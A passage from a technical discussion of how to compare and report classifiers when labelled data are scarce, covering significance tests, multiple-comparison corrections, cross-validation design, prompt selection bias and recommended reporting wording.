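Suppose the laboratory tests both classifiers on a single split with 20 held-out messages. A gets 17 right and B gets 15. They disagree on four messages, A is right on three of them, and McNemar's test gives p = 0.63. A rough 95% interval for A's lead runs from −9 to 29 points, so this result would not justify reporting that the classifiers perform equally well. If A's true lead were 7 points and the two disagreed on 17% of messages, a test on 20 messages would detect the lead only about 1% of the time.

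Similar p-values can also come from very different evidence. On two of the datasets Benavoli and colleagues used, p was about 0.6. Their reported averages and p-values imply 95% intervals of about −1.3 to 0.8 points for the difference between the classifiers on one dataset, and −1.3 to 2.2 points on the other. The first interval comes close to showing that the classifiers are interchangeable, while the second includes differences that might matter.

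### Ten comparisons instead of one

Comparing each pair of five classifiers takes ten tests. If all the classifiers are equally accurate and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive in m tests is 1 − (1 − f)^m, where f is the false positive rate of a single test.

| Number of tests | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid tests, f = 5% | 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
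| t-tests over folds, f = 19% | 19% | 47% | 65% | 88% | 99% |

Ten comparisons among five classifiers on the same data are not independent, so these figures are only a guide. If each test is valid, the chance of at least one false positive is at most ten times 5%, or 50%, however the comparisons depend on each other.

The Bonferroni correction uses this limit and divides the threshold by the number of tests, so that ten tests each need p below 0.005. Holm's correction gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. The researcher

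1. sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest;
2. compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on;
3. stops at the first one that isn't below its threshold, and treats it and all larger ones as non-significant.

Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, gives an example with the decision tree program C4.5. Three tuned versions compete with the untuned one:

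| Tuned setting | p | Holm's threshold | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf size and pruning | 0.016 | 0.017 | yes |
| Leaf size only | 0.019 | 0.025 | yes |
| Pruning only | 0.607 | 0.050 | no |

Bonferroni would hold all three to 0.017 and miss the second.

To see why Holm's correction works, suppose that m₀ of the m comparisons involve no real difference. Before the procedure makes its first false rejection, it can have rejected at most the m − m₀ real differences, so the threshold at that point is at most 0.05/m₀. The chance that any of m₀ valid p-values falls below 0.05/m₀ is at most 5%. (Both Demšar and Benavoli and colleagues write that Bonferroni assumes independent tests, but neither correction needs that.)

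The argument holds only if each p-value is valid, meaning that it falls below 0.005 at most 0.5% of the time when there is no difference. If a ten-fold t-test has a 19% false positive rate at the 0.05 threshold and the differences are normally distributed, its p-value would fall below 0.005 about 4.6% of the time when there is no difference. Ten such tests, if independent, would still produce at least one false positive about 37% of the time with Holm's correction, nearly as often as ten valid tests without correction. With 30 repetitions of the cross-validation, about two thirds of the individual tests would give p-values below 0.005 even with no difference.

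It is also hard to decide how many tests to count. Benavoli and colleagues object that one analyst who compares a single classifier with four others uses a threshold of 0.0125, while another who compares all five with each other uses 0.005, so the two can reach different conclusions from the same numbers. Demšar sees this as a reason to run only the tests that the research question requires. A researcher who wants to know whether a new method beats the existing ones should compare it with each of them, but not compare the existing ones with each other.

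### The number of folds as a hidden choice

Researchers rarely count the cross-validation settings they could have used. Jafrasteh and colleagues measured how much these settings alone change the p-value, using their pairs of classifiers made by adding and subtracting the same random numbers. Their three tasks used brain scans to tell boys from girls (1,000 children), people with autism from others (600 people), and patients with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people (444 people). For each combination of two to 50 folds and one to ten repetitions, they made 100 pairs and recorded how often p fell below 0.05, which they call the positive rate.

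As with the children's scans, p-values on the other two tasks tended to fall with more folds and more repetitions. The corrected t-test gave larger p-values than the ordinary one, but they also depended on the settings and were still lower with 50 folds than with two on all three tasks. The pattern was much the same with small neural networks, and with permutation tests in place of t-tests. McNemar's test and DeLong's test, which pool the item-level results of one run, depended less on the number of folds.

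Jafrasteh and colleagues then compared five ordinary classifiers, including logistic regression and a random forest, using four significance tests and 25 combinations of folds and repetitions. That gives 100 results for each pair of classifiers. On the task of telling boys from girls, nearly every pair differed significantly in at least one result, but no pair did in all 100. For Alzheimer's disease, all five accuracies were between 78% and 80%, yet some combinations gave a significant difference.

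These classifiers may really differ, so the significant results are not necessarily all errors. Some of the variation is also legitimate, since two-fold cross-validation trains on half the data and 50-fold on 98% of it, and the better method can change with the amount of data. But if a researcher tries several combinations and reports only the smallest p-value, that p-value doesn't account for the other tests. Jafrasteh and colleagues suggest that everyone use McNemar's or DeLong's test, so that results are at least comparable. That would remove one way to search for a significant result, but a test can be insensitive to the number of folds and still have the wrong false positive rate. McNemar's test found the most differences among the five classifiers, in 44% of cases compared with 33% for the corrected t-test.

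### Choosing prompts and settings on the scored folds

Trying many versions and reporting the best also inflates the reported accuracy. Suppose a laboratory writes ten prompts, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and scores them all on the same 50 examples. Each score has a standard error of about 5.7 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 89% on average. Prompts tend to fail on the same examples, which reduces the effect, but even with a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, the best would average about 86%. Picking the best of many hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) or checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) inflates accuracy in the same way.

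The documentation of tidymodels, a collection of R packages for machine learning, cites a 2009 experiment on pure noise, where the true error was 50%. With 40 examples and 1,000 features, the tuned cross-validation error of nearest shrunken centroids, a relative of nearest class mean, was 38.4%. The estimate for a decision tree was only 0.2 points too low, so how far the estimate falls below the true error depends heavily on the method.

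In May 2026, Roth measured the effects of several such faults on two-class tabular datasets. In one experiment, Roth picked the best of ten model configurations by its score on the test data and compared that score with that of a configuration picked at random. In another, Roth reported the best of ten random seeds instead of the average. In a third, Roth fitted the feature scaling on all the data, including the test data, a mistake that textbooks often warn against. The table shows how much each fault raised the AUC on smaller samples drawn from larger datasets.

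| Examples | Best of ten configurations | Best of ten seeds | Scaling fitted on all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +0.115 | +0.137 | +0.005 |
| 100 | +0.083 | +0.105 | +0.003 |
| 500 | +0.049 | +0.060 | 0.000 |
| 2,000 | +0.053 | +0.059 | +0.001 |
| 10,000 | +0.039 | +0.005 | 0.000 |

With 50 examples, choosing on the test data did more than 20 times as much harm as the scaling mistake. Using the test data to decide when to stop training added an average of 0.008 across the full datasets.

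Part of the gain in the second column is real, because some configurations are better than others and a sound procedure would often find them too. Roth estimates that noise accounts for about 95% of the gain at 50 examples and only 10% at 10,000. This estimate assumes that the gain from choosing a seed is pure noise, which fits the figures poorly. Noise should shrink about sixfold between 50 and 2,000 examples, but the gain from choosing a seed only halved, then almost vanished by 10,000. In a separate experiment by Roth, the best of ten seeds gained just 0.016 with random forests and nothing with logistic regression, which gives the same model for every seed. The exact split between noise and real gain is therefore doubtful, and none of these datasets contained text or images. The large inflation at 50 examples is still what one would expect from picking the best of ten noisy scores.

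To avoid the inflation, the laboratory can tune inside each training fold. With 50 examples, five folds and ten prompts, it

1. sets one fold of ten examples aside;
2. compares the ten prompts by four-fold cross-validation on the other 40;
3. keeps the best prompt and scores it once on the ten;
4. does the same for the other four folds and averages the five scores.

Researchers call this nested cross-validation too, although the method of Bates and colleagues has a different purpose, which is to estimate a standard error. Here, each fold's prompt is scored on examples that were not used to choose it. The chosen prompt may differ between the five folds, so the average score describes the procedure of trying these ten prompts and keeping the best, not any single prompt. With one call per item, the laboratory needs 2,050 model calls instead of 500. The five scores are still not independent.

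### True few-shot learning

Tuning inside the folds keeps the tuning from inflating the score, but it doesn't ensure a good choice. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) showed how much of the reported success of few-shot prompting had come from choosing prompts on large labelled sets. They argued that a prompt with five examples, tuned on 500 others, uses 505 labels and should be compared with an ordinary classifier trained on all 505. They used the term *true few-shot learning* only for methods that make every choice with the few given examples.

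They tested nine language models, up to the largest GPT-3, on 41 kinds of factual question, such as where a person was born. For each kind, they used leave-one-out cross-validation on five labelled examples to choose among about 12 prompts. To avoid ties, they scored the prompts by the probability the model gave to the right answer, and averaged over all 120 orders of the five examples.

On average, the chosen prompts were slightly better than random ones but 5 to 7 points worse than the best. With the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for guessing. For most of the other models, the chosen prompt beat the average prompt only about 56% of the time. Raising the number of examples to 40 did not consistently improve the results.

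The gap to the best prompt is probably somewhat exaggerated, because Perez and colleagues seem to have picked the best prompt for each kind of question by its accuracy on about 120 held-out examples and then reported its accuracy on the same examples. They describe this fault themselves.

The second experiment used ADAPET, then the leading few-shot method on the SuperGLUE language tasks, with 32 examples per task. ADAPET's developers had chosen its settings using validation data.

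| How the settings were chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| Best, according to validation data | 77.2 |
| At random | 73.9 |
| By cross-validation on the 32 examples | 73.0 |

An earlier method, PET, had scored 74.1, so ADAPET's lead disappeared without the extra labels. PET's score may also have benefited from tuning. These models are old, but Luo and colleagues' 2026 results on image classifiers suggest the same conclusion.

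### Comparing methods across several datasets

Many papers claim that a method is better in general and support the claim with results from several datasets. Demšar pointed out that this makes the statistics easier in one respect, because each dataset, if independent of the others, supplies one independent difference between the methods' scores. Cross-validation then only has to provide the scores. Dependence between folds makes those scores noisier but doesn't invalidate a test that treats the datasets as the sample.

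Demšar advised against an ordinary t-test on these differences. A gain of two points may mean much more on one dataset than on another, one extreme dataset can dominate the average, and fewer than about 30 datasets are too few to check whether the differences are normally distributed. Demšar recommended the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size, ignoring the sign, and adds up the ranks for each method's wins. In Demšar's example with 14 datasets, the rank sums were 93 for the tuned C4.5 and 12 for the untuned one. The tuned version was significantly better, since the test requires the smaller sum to be 21 or less. The test needs at least six datasets, because even five wins out of five give a two-sided p of 0.06.

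For more than two methods, Demšar recommends the Friedman test, which ranks the k methods on each of N datasets and compares their average ranks R₁ to R_k:

χ² = 12N / (k(k + 1)) × [ΣR² − k(k + 1)²/4].

If all k methods were equal, each average rank would be near (k + 1)/2. The four versions of C4.5 had average ranks of 3.14, 2.89, 2.00 and 1.96, which gives χ² = 9.28 and p of about 0.03, so at least one version differs from the others. When every pair is compared, a difference must be at least 1.25 ranks to be significant, and the largest was 1.18. Differences were significant only when the other versions were compared just with the untuned one, as in the example of Holm's correction above.

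Some researchers count only the datasets on which a method wins significantly, a practice Demšar argues against with a thought experiment. If A beats B on all of 1,000 datasets, but never by a significant margin, chance could explain any one of the wins but not all of them.

Corani and Benavoli point out that the signed-rank test treats every dataset's difference as equally certain, although one may come from 50 examples and another from 50,000. With many datasets, it can also give a low p-value for a difference too small to matter. Benavoli and colleagues compared J48, a version of C4.5, with a slight variant of it on their 54 datasets. The p-value was below 0.001, but the two accuracies were nearly always within a point of each other.

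### A range of practically equal accuracies

Benavoli and colleagues propose testing whether a difference is large enough to matter, rather than whether there is any difference. They regard two classifiers as practically equal if their accuracies differ by less than one percentage point, and call this range the *region of practical equivalence*. For the 100 messages and a single ten-fold run, the Bayesian version of the corrected t-test gives a 90% probability that A is better by more than one point, a 5% probability that B is, and a 5% probability that the two are practically equal. Benavoli and colleagues suggest drawing a conclusion only when one of the three probabilities exceeds 95%, so this comparison remains undecided.

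They applied the rule to ten pairs of classifiers on 54 datasets, 540 comparisons in all:

| Corrected t-test | Practically different | Practically equal | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant (199) | 142 | 6 | 51 |
| Not significant (341) | 0 | 74 | 267 |

Unlike a p-value, the method can support a claim that two classifiers perform equally. But of the 74 cases where it did, 40 compared J48 with a near-identical variant. Equality is hard to show with few examples. If two classifiers disagree on 17% of items and get exactly the same number right, the method needs about 6,500 independent test items to put the probability of practical equality at 95%.

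People disagree most about how wide the range should be. *How to choose between different Bayesian posterior indices for hypothesis testing* (2020) limits the method to fields with widely accepted standards for what counts as equal, and machine learning has none. Roth used ±0.02 for AUC, twice as wide as the range Benavoli and colleagues chose for accuracy. For the 100 messages, widening the range from one point to five raises the probability of practical equality from 5% to 32%.

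A related rule depends on whether the most credible 95% of values lie entirely inside or entirely outside the range. *Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE) Procedure* (2019) criticises this rule because it gives the same "undecided" result for a near miss and an even split, and favours reporting the probabilities, as Benavoli and colleagues do. According to *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016), a test with such a range also tends to miss more real differences than the signed-rank test, which tests for any difference.

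The advantage may come more from the range than from Bayesian statistics. In the simulations in *re:Linde et al. (2021)* (2021), researchers could tune Bayesian and conventional equivalence tests to behave almost identically.

Benavoli and colleagues argue that Bayesian analysts usually needn't worry about multiple comparisons, because exact equality between classifiers is hardly believable and the range of practical equivalence already reduces false alarms. They also mention models that analyse all the classifiers together and pull extreme estimates towards the rest, but leave this to future work. Without such a model or an informative prior, the probability that one classifier is better than another carries the same information as the p-value. A laboratory that tries ten prompts and reports only the winner's probability therefore overstates its evidence as much as one that reports only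 the smallest p-value.

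## How should two classifiers be compared and reported when labelled data are scarce?

Repeating cross-validation seems harmful in one set of experiments and helpful in another. In simulations by Zeng and colleagues, 30 repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation raised the t-test's false positive rate from 19% to 77%. Eve and colleagues nevertheless advise researchers to "split repeatedly".

The two results are compatible. Averaging over more splits makes an estimate more reliable up to a limit, but its naive standard error keeps shrinking past that limit, as if every split came from new data. Zeng and colleagues likewise blame the combination of repetition with tests that assume independence, not repetition itself. A laboratory can therefore repeat cross-validation as often as it likes, as long as it doesn't treat the splits as independent when it calculates the uncertainty.

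### How much repeated splitting improves an estimate

Eve and colleagues measure the improvement as a *sample gain*. To find it, they

1. draw a small study set from a very large labelled dataset;
2. split it at random into 80% for training and 20% for testing, K times, and train a model on each split;
3. subtract each model's true score, measured on a huge separate set, from its test score;
4. average the K errors;
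5. repeat this with many new study sets and compute the variance of the average.

The sample gain is the test-set size that a single split would need to match the variance of the average over several splits, divided by the actual size of each test set. If 20 splits with 100 test images each have a gain of 8, their average has the same variance as the result from one split with 800 test images.

| Data and model | 5 splits | 20 splits | 200 splits |
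|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated regression, ridge | 2.7 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| Simulated regression, small neural network | 3.3 | 6.8 | 9.9 |
| Simulated regression, random features | 3.6 | 8.6 | 14.8 |
| Cancer in tissue images, MobileNetV2 | 4.6 | 7.6 | – |
| Star ratings of Yelp reviews, Qwen3-0.6B | 2.9 | 6.1 | – |
| Star ratings of Yelp reviews, XLM-RoBERTa | 3.6 | 11.1 | – |

The figures for images and reviews come from only 50 study sets each, so they are rough. The 95% interval for the 11.1 figure is 7.9 to 16.7.

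The gain for ridge regression levels off near 5 because its models hardly differ between splits. They make nearly the same errors, so testing an example a second time adds almost nothing. Repetition therefore helps little once every example in the study set has been tested, and that set is five times as large as one test set. Five random splits don't test every example, because each one has a 33% chance of never landing in a test set. Ordinary five-fold cross-validation tests every example once, so it should reach a gain of about 5 with five training runs. Nearest class mean on frozen features is also stable, so it probably gains little from further repetitions.

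Unstable models gain more because models from different splits get different examples wrong, and averaging over them also removes some of that noise. When Eve and colleagues ran five-fold cross-validation on the tissue images, one complete run gave three networks gains of 3.9 to 6.3, and four runs gave gains of 6.6 to 8.5. Training 20 times on one fixed split with new random seeds helps much less. In the simulation with 100 training examples, it gave the small neural network a gain of 2.1, compared with 6.7 for 20 different splits, and gave ridge regression no gain.

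The gains are smaller with very few labels, because each example strongly influences the models it helps train. In the simulations with five or ten training examples, 20 splits gave gains of 2.2 to 4.0. At every training-set size, 20 splits still gave larger gains than five.

### When to stop splitting

For a classifier that takes seconds to train, a laboratory can simply run 100 splits. For a slow one, Eve and colleagues offer a stopping rule that needs no extra labels. After three random splits, or five for a steadier result, the laboratory takes the examples that two splits both tested and computes the correlation between the two models' errors on them. The average correlation over all pairs of splits, multiplied by the share of the data in each test set, is the *redundancy*, ω. The gain from K splits is then roughly

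K / (1 + (K − 1)ω).

With 20% test sets, ω is at most 0.2, and the gain can't exceed 5 when ω is 0.2. More splits may be worthwhile if ω is near zero.

The rule is more reliable for deciding when to stop than when to continue. In a test on 243 simulated setups, none of the runs in the highest third for redundancy had a gain of 8 or more after 20 splits, but only a third of the runs in the lowest third had a gain of 7 or more. With 50 examples and test sets of ten, two random test sets share two examples on average, so three splits provide about six pairs of results, which is very few for estimating a correlation. The rule also requires a measure that averages over single examples, such as accuracy, so it doesn't work for AUC.

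### What the sample gain leaves out

The sample gain compares each model's test score with its own true score, so it doesn't measure differences in how good the models are. All the models from one study set learn from the same few examples. If those happen to be good training examples, every model will be better than the procedure's average, however many times the laboratory splits the data.

Suppose a laboratory has 50 labelled examples and tests on ten at a time, with an accuracy of about 80%. The test noise of a single split has a variance of 160 squared percentage points, and a fivefold gain in effective test sample size reduces it to 32. Suppose also that the choice of the 50 examples shifts the true accuracy of all the models together, with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the two kinds of error are independent, this adds 16 to both variances, so the total falls from 176 to 48.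 The standard error for the procedure's average accuracy is then 6.9 points, compared with 5.7 if only test noise is counted.

In the experiments on tissue images, this remaining variation was much smaller with more training images. Eve and colleagues averaged each network's true accuracy over 20 splits and compared the networks. The standard deviation of the gap between two networks across study sets was about 3 points with 24 training images and less than 1 point with 400.

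### The right order without a significant result

Repeated splitting also helps identify the better of two methods. The next table compares three networks (DenseNet121, MobileNetV2 and WideResNet101) in pairs on the tissue images, using 50 study sets of each size.

| Better and worse network | Training images | True gap | Right order, 1 split | Right order, 20 splits | Corrected t-test significant, 20 splits |
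|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, MobileNet | 24 | 2.6 points | 38% | 56% | 0% |
| DenseNet, WideResNet | 80 | 6.7 points | 70% | 100% | 6% |
| MobileNet, DenseNet | 240 | 0.9 points | 46% | 82% | 0% |
| DenseNet, WideResNet | 400 | 3.6 points | 72% | 100% | 10% |
| MobileNet, WideResNet | 640 | 4.0 points | 74% | 100% | 26% |

With 80 training images, DenseNet beat WideResNet on average over 20 splits in every run, but the difference was significant in only 6% of runs under the corrected t-test. Eve and colleagues attribute this to the correction, which keeps the standard error above a minimum no matter how many splits are used. When they compared each network with itself, the test gave a false positive in less than 3% of runs on average, below the nominal 5%.

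For these networks, the correction seems too cautious. If its standard error were right, a gap that has the right sign in all 50 runs should be significant in at least roughly 30% of them. In Zeng and colleagues' main simulations, by contrast, the same test had slightly too many false positives, so the correlation it assumes can evidently be too high or too low. A laboratory that has to pick one of two methods should pick the one with the higher average, even if the difference isn't significant, but it shouldn't claim to have shown that this method is better.

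Comparing two methods on a single split can favour the less accurate one most of the time. With 3,000 training reviews from Yelp, the language model BERT was 0.6 points more accurate on average than XLM-RoBERTa, yet BERT was ahead in only 24% of runs that used one split. XLM-RoBERTa usually won but occasionally failed to learn the task, and a single split seldom includes one of these failures. With 20 splits, BERT was ahead in 56% of runs.

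### When cross-validation improves on a single held-out set

Cross-validation tests every example, but it can't always extract as much information as the same number of fresh test examples would give. In November 2025, Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2025), in *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error*, worked out how large the loss can be. They considered the average squared error of the estimate for the classifier trained on the full dataset, under the least favourable data distribution. With n examples and K folds, this error grows or shrinks in proportion to the following quantities:

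| Estimate | Worst-case squared error |
|---|---|
| n fresh test examples | 1/n |
| Cross-validation, any classifier that minimises its training errors | √K/n or more |
| Cross-validation, least favourable training algorithms | K/n |
| A single fold of n/K examples | K/n |

The √K comes from an extreme case in which all examples look identical and their labels are coin flips. A classifier that minimises its training errors can only predict the most common label, like the majority classifier discussed earlier. With 50 such labels, five-fold cross-validation has a standard deviation of 9.9 points, which makes it about as precise as a test on 25 fresh examples and far more precise than a single fold of ten.

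The algorithms in the third row gain only a constant factor over a single fold, but Nachum and colleagues designed them to do so. One of them predicts the same class for every input, chosen by whether the number of positive training labels falls in an odd or an even band. The theorems show that no general guarantee is possible, but they give little information about how a few-shot classifier performs on ordinary data.

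They also show that no number of folds is best for every problem. With the majority classifier, the error is smaller with few folds than with many. But a learner that must solve a system of equations exactly can fail if even a few examples are missing, so it does best with as many folds as possible. *Optimal Hold-Out Size in Cross-Validation* also concludes that the best hold-out size depends on the model and the dataset. A laboratory should therefore fix the number of folds before it sees any results.

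On real data, cross-validation helps most when labels are scarce. *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (2026) reports that on small medical image datasets, cross-validation predicted later test performance much more accurately than a single held-out set did, though this advantage shrank as the datasets grew. The final classifiers were about equally good under both designs, so cross-validation mainly improved the performance estimates. Yet Eve and colleagues cite an analysis of 10,963 healthcare studies in which fewer than 14% reportedly used cross-validation.

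### Three designs for 100 labelled messages

In the earlier example, a laboratory has 100 labelled messages, classifier A leads classifier B by 7 points, and the two disagree on 17% of messages. The laboratory could hold out some of the messages, cross-validate, or label more messages for testing.

| Design | Question | Training messages | 95% margin for A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold out 20 messages | Which of these two trained classifiers is better? | 80 | ±18 points |
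| Ten-fold cross-validation with the corrected t-test | Which training procedure is better on average? | 90 | ±10 points for one run, ±6 for 30 |
| Label 265 new messages | Which of these two trained classifiers is better? | 100 | ±5 points |

The cross-validation margins assume a between-fold correlation of 0.1. The other two margins leave out the variation from retraining, because they apply only to two particular classifiers that are already trained.

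Holding out 20 messages keeps the test results independent, so ordinary paired tests are valid. It suits a laboratory that can train its classifiers only once. But Zeng and colleagues advise against it for small samples because the result depends heavily on the split. Rare classes make this worse. In a teaching example by Baygin and colleagues, an unstratified test set of 18 examples contains about three positives on average, and about 3% of such test sets would contain none. Stratified five-fold cross-validation of the same data puts four positives in every fold. A laboratory that does use a held-out set must not draw a new split after seeing the result.

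Cross-validation is the better choice when the laboratory can't obtain more labels and wants to compare training procedures, as most papers on few-shot methods do. With 100 messages or fewer, the corrected t-test is usually preferable to SHARP, because SHARP would train each classifier on less than half of the messages.

**Labelling more messages** is the best option if the laboratory can afford it. The classifiers can then be trained on all 100 original messages and tested on the new ones, so the analysis needs no assumption about correlated folds. To evaluate the training procedures as well, the laboratory could use the new messages to test several classifiers, each trained on a different sample.

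The laboratory also doesn't need to label every message. Messages to which A and B give the same label don't affect the difference in their accuracy, so the laboratory can run both classifiers on 265 unlabelled messages and have an expert label only those on which they disagree, about 45 in this example. This gives exactly the same estimate of A's lead as labelling all 265, but it doesn't give the accuracy of either classifier. The laboratory has to choose the 265 messages at random from the source it cares about, and the expert shouldn't see which classifier gave which label.

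None of these designs shows that A would do better on messages from another source. To check that, Zeng and colleagues suggest running a valid test on each of two to five datasets and seeing whether the results agree. With more than five datasets, they recommend a signed-rank test across them, but warn that it has little power with fewer than ten.

### What a report should state

For studies that compare models by cross-validation, Zeng and colleagues recommend stating four things:

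1. the number of folds;
2. the number of repetitions;
3. the test, and whether it is one-sided or two-sided;
4. how the researchers combined the fold results, and how many numbers they entered into the test.

The fourth matters because the corrected t-test works reasonably well on fold-level differences but not on averages over whole repetitions. The word "bootstrap" also needs explaining, because it can mean resampling the training data or only the finished results.

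A reader of a few-shot study needs some further information.

A report should state whether a result describes one trained classifier or a training procedure, and give the number of training examples. The University of Edinburgh course notes *w2d error bars* point out that a standard error from a test set doesn't show whether the method would work well if retrained.

"85% ± 4%" is ambiguous unless the paper gives the interval formula, because the 4% could be a standard deviation over folds, a standard error or a 95% margin. Zeng and colleagues left 54 studies out of their main analysis because those studies reported only intervals and few explained how they had computed them.

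In the *Reproducibility Checklist* used for its 2021 conference, the Association for Computational Linguistics asks researchers to report the number of training and evaluation runs, the range of each setting they tuned, and the method and criterion they used to choose its value. The same applies to every prompt they tried with a language model. Researchers should also say whether they tuned inside the training folds.

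The report should state how many random seeds were used and whether the seed changed along with the split. The Edinburgh notes suggest reporting the standard deviation across trained models, without dividing it by the square root of the number of models, to show how much a future training run is likely to differ from the average.

Researchers can publish the item-level predictions in a small file with one row for each test of each message. Each row gives the repetition, the fold, the true label and both classifiers' answers. Thirty repetitions of cross-validation on 100 messages produce 3,000 rows. Other researchers can use the file to apply a different test, or to check whether a few odd messages account for the whole difference between the classifiers.

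### A results sentence and its correction

Suppose the laboratory repeats ten-fold cross-validation 30 times and enters all 300 differences into an ordinary t-test. Its paper might then contain this sentence:

> Classifier A (85%) significantly outperformed classifier B (78%) in cross-validation (p < 0.001).

The accuracies may be perfectly good estimates, but the p-value treats 100 messages as if they were thousands. The sentence also omits the size of the dataset, the test and the uncertainty of the difference. A better version keeps the repetitions and corrects the rest:

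> We compared A and B by stratified ten-fold cross-validation on 100 messages, repeated 30 times with the same folds for both, and chose all settings using only the training folds. A averaged 85% and B 78%, a difference of 7 points (95% interval 0.7 to 13.3; two-sided corrected resampled t-test on 300 fold-level differences, p = 0.03). The 7 points estimate the average difference between the two procedures when they train on 90 messages. The test assumes a between-fold correlation of 0.10; at 0.15, p would be 0.08, so the evidence for A is suggestive but not conclusive. We provide both classifiers' predictions for every message, fold and repetition.
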